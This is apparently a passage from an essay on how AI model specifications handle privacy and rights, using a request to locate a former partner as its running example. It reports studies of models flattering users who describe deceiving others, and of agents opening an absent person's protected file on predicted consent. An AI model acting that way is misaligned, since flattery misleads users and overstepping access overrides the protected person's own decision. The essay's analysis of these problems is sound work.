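
Tracking a former partner isn't on the list. Claude has to weigh privacy and freedom from undue surveillance with many other values, including people's welfare, autonomy and access to information. So for a case like Greg's, the constitution is closer to goal rights, but without the numbers. In one of its examples, Claude should help a user reset a bank account password, but not if the user says the account belongs to their grandmother and they want to steal her money.

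The constitution also has contractualist elements. It favours acting in ways that a wide variety of people could reasonably accept. For doubtful requests, it recommends imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. If 1,000 people ask how to find a former partner and 50 of them are dangerous, the model should consider how the same policy would affect all 1,000 former partners. This exercise suits a contractualist, but a welfarist could also do it by adding up the results.

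### What models do

Publishing a rule doesn't ensure that a model will follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' own specifications. A program wrote prompts to elicit violations, and each developer's own model judged the answers. The gaps in compliance reached 20 per cent. A judge from the same company may share the tested model's blind spots, so the method sets only a minimum standard of consistency. The test also covers every kind of rule, so the figure doesn't measure how often models break rules that protect third parties.

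*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) looked more directly at conflicts between users and other people. It compared 11 models' responses to users' accounts of their actions with human judgements. The models endorsed the users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even where the user described manipulating or deceiving someone. On Reddit posts whose readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer about half the time. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who dealt with a flattering model became surer they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Approving of an act is different from carrying it out, but a model given only Greg's side will tend to agree with him.

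Levine and colleagues tested whether models can tell when a rule should give way. They wrote 240 cases for AI agents, half of them easy and half hard. In one, an agent has to decide whether to open the protected file of a research collaborator whom nobody can reach. In the hard cases, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone, including the person it protects. In the easy ones, only the rule-breaker would gain. Four models answered under four kinds of prompt:

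| Prompt | Easy cases | Hard cases | Length of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a verdict only | nearly perfect | noticeably worse | shortest |
| Apply the relevant rules | nearly perfect | poor | short |
| Simulate a negotiation | nearly perfect | nearly perfect | longest |
| Choose a method first | nearly perfect | between the two methods | in between |

The researchers set the correct answers by working out what the parties would agree to. A model told to simulate an agreement would be expected to reach the same answers, so the experiment shows that models can follow the method, not that the method is right. Greg's request would be an easy case, since only he would gain. The hard cases are more worrying for rights because they reward a model for breaking a rule on the grounds that the absent collaborator *would* consent, which replaces the person's decision with the model's prediction.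 Levine and colleagues do say, as an outer limit, that a user shouldn't be able to direct an agent to harm others severely or permanently.

Even a model that passes such tests may behave differently in use. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that general principles seldom settle what to do in a concrete case, and that how a model interprets them appears only in the answers it gives in use. An audit based on other answers can miss the failures. For example, "Respect privacy" doesn't settle whether Ines's new workplace, which she has announced on a public website, is private when Greg asks about it.

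### Who chooses the rights

Ng and other welfarists can reply that somebody had to decide that Ines has a right to privacy, and that Greg has no right to know where the mother of his child lives. A preference-satisfaction target at least lets both of them affect the result. A list of rights gives that power to whoever writes the list, at present usually a company. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers have had little independent guidance on writing model specs.

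The people who write the list share this power with those who apply it. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares the annotators who apply a developer's principles to judges, who have to interpret vague laws and settle conflicts between them. Judges have to publish their reasons, and other courts can overrule them. Neither is true of annotators, and their choices may give a model an unearned appearance of ethical compliance.

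Part of the objection also applies to preference satisfaction, since filters like Harsanyi's rest on somebody's moral judgement. Written principles require judgement too, according to Edelman and colleagues, because vague ones fail in new situations and developers have to keep patching them. Although someone has to choose under either design, a welfarist has a single standard for deciding which rights to recognise, while a believer in independent rights has to defend them one at a time.

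Contractualists answer that nobody needs to know which rights are true. Gabriel argued in 2020 that the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection. Levine and colleagues suggest taking many of the rules from democratic lawmaking, where people with different values have already reached a settlement. This works well for Greg's request because many countries have laws against stalking, which legislators passed after long public argument. A developer who follows those laws isn't imposing personal preferences.

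Laws can also be unjust. For years, a Saudi government app helped men control whether the women under their guardianship could travel abroad. A developer who followed the local rules would have built an assistant that helped men do this, while one who refused would have been relying on a view about women's rights that the local authorities rejected. A welfarist would also have refused if the women lost more than the men gained. Someone who believes that women have a right to travel wouldn't need to compare those gains and losses, but would have to explain to the authorities why they are bound by that right.
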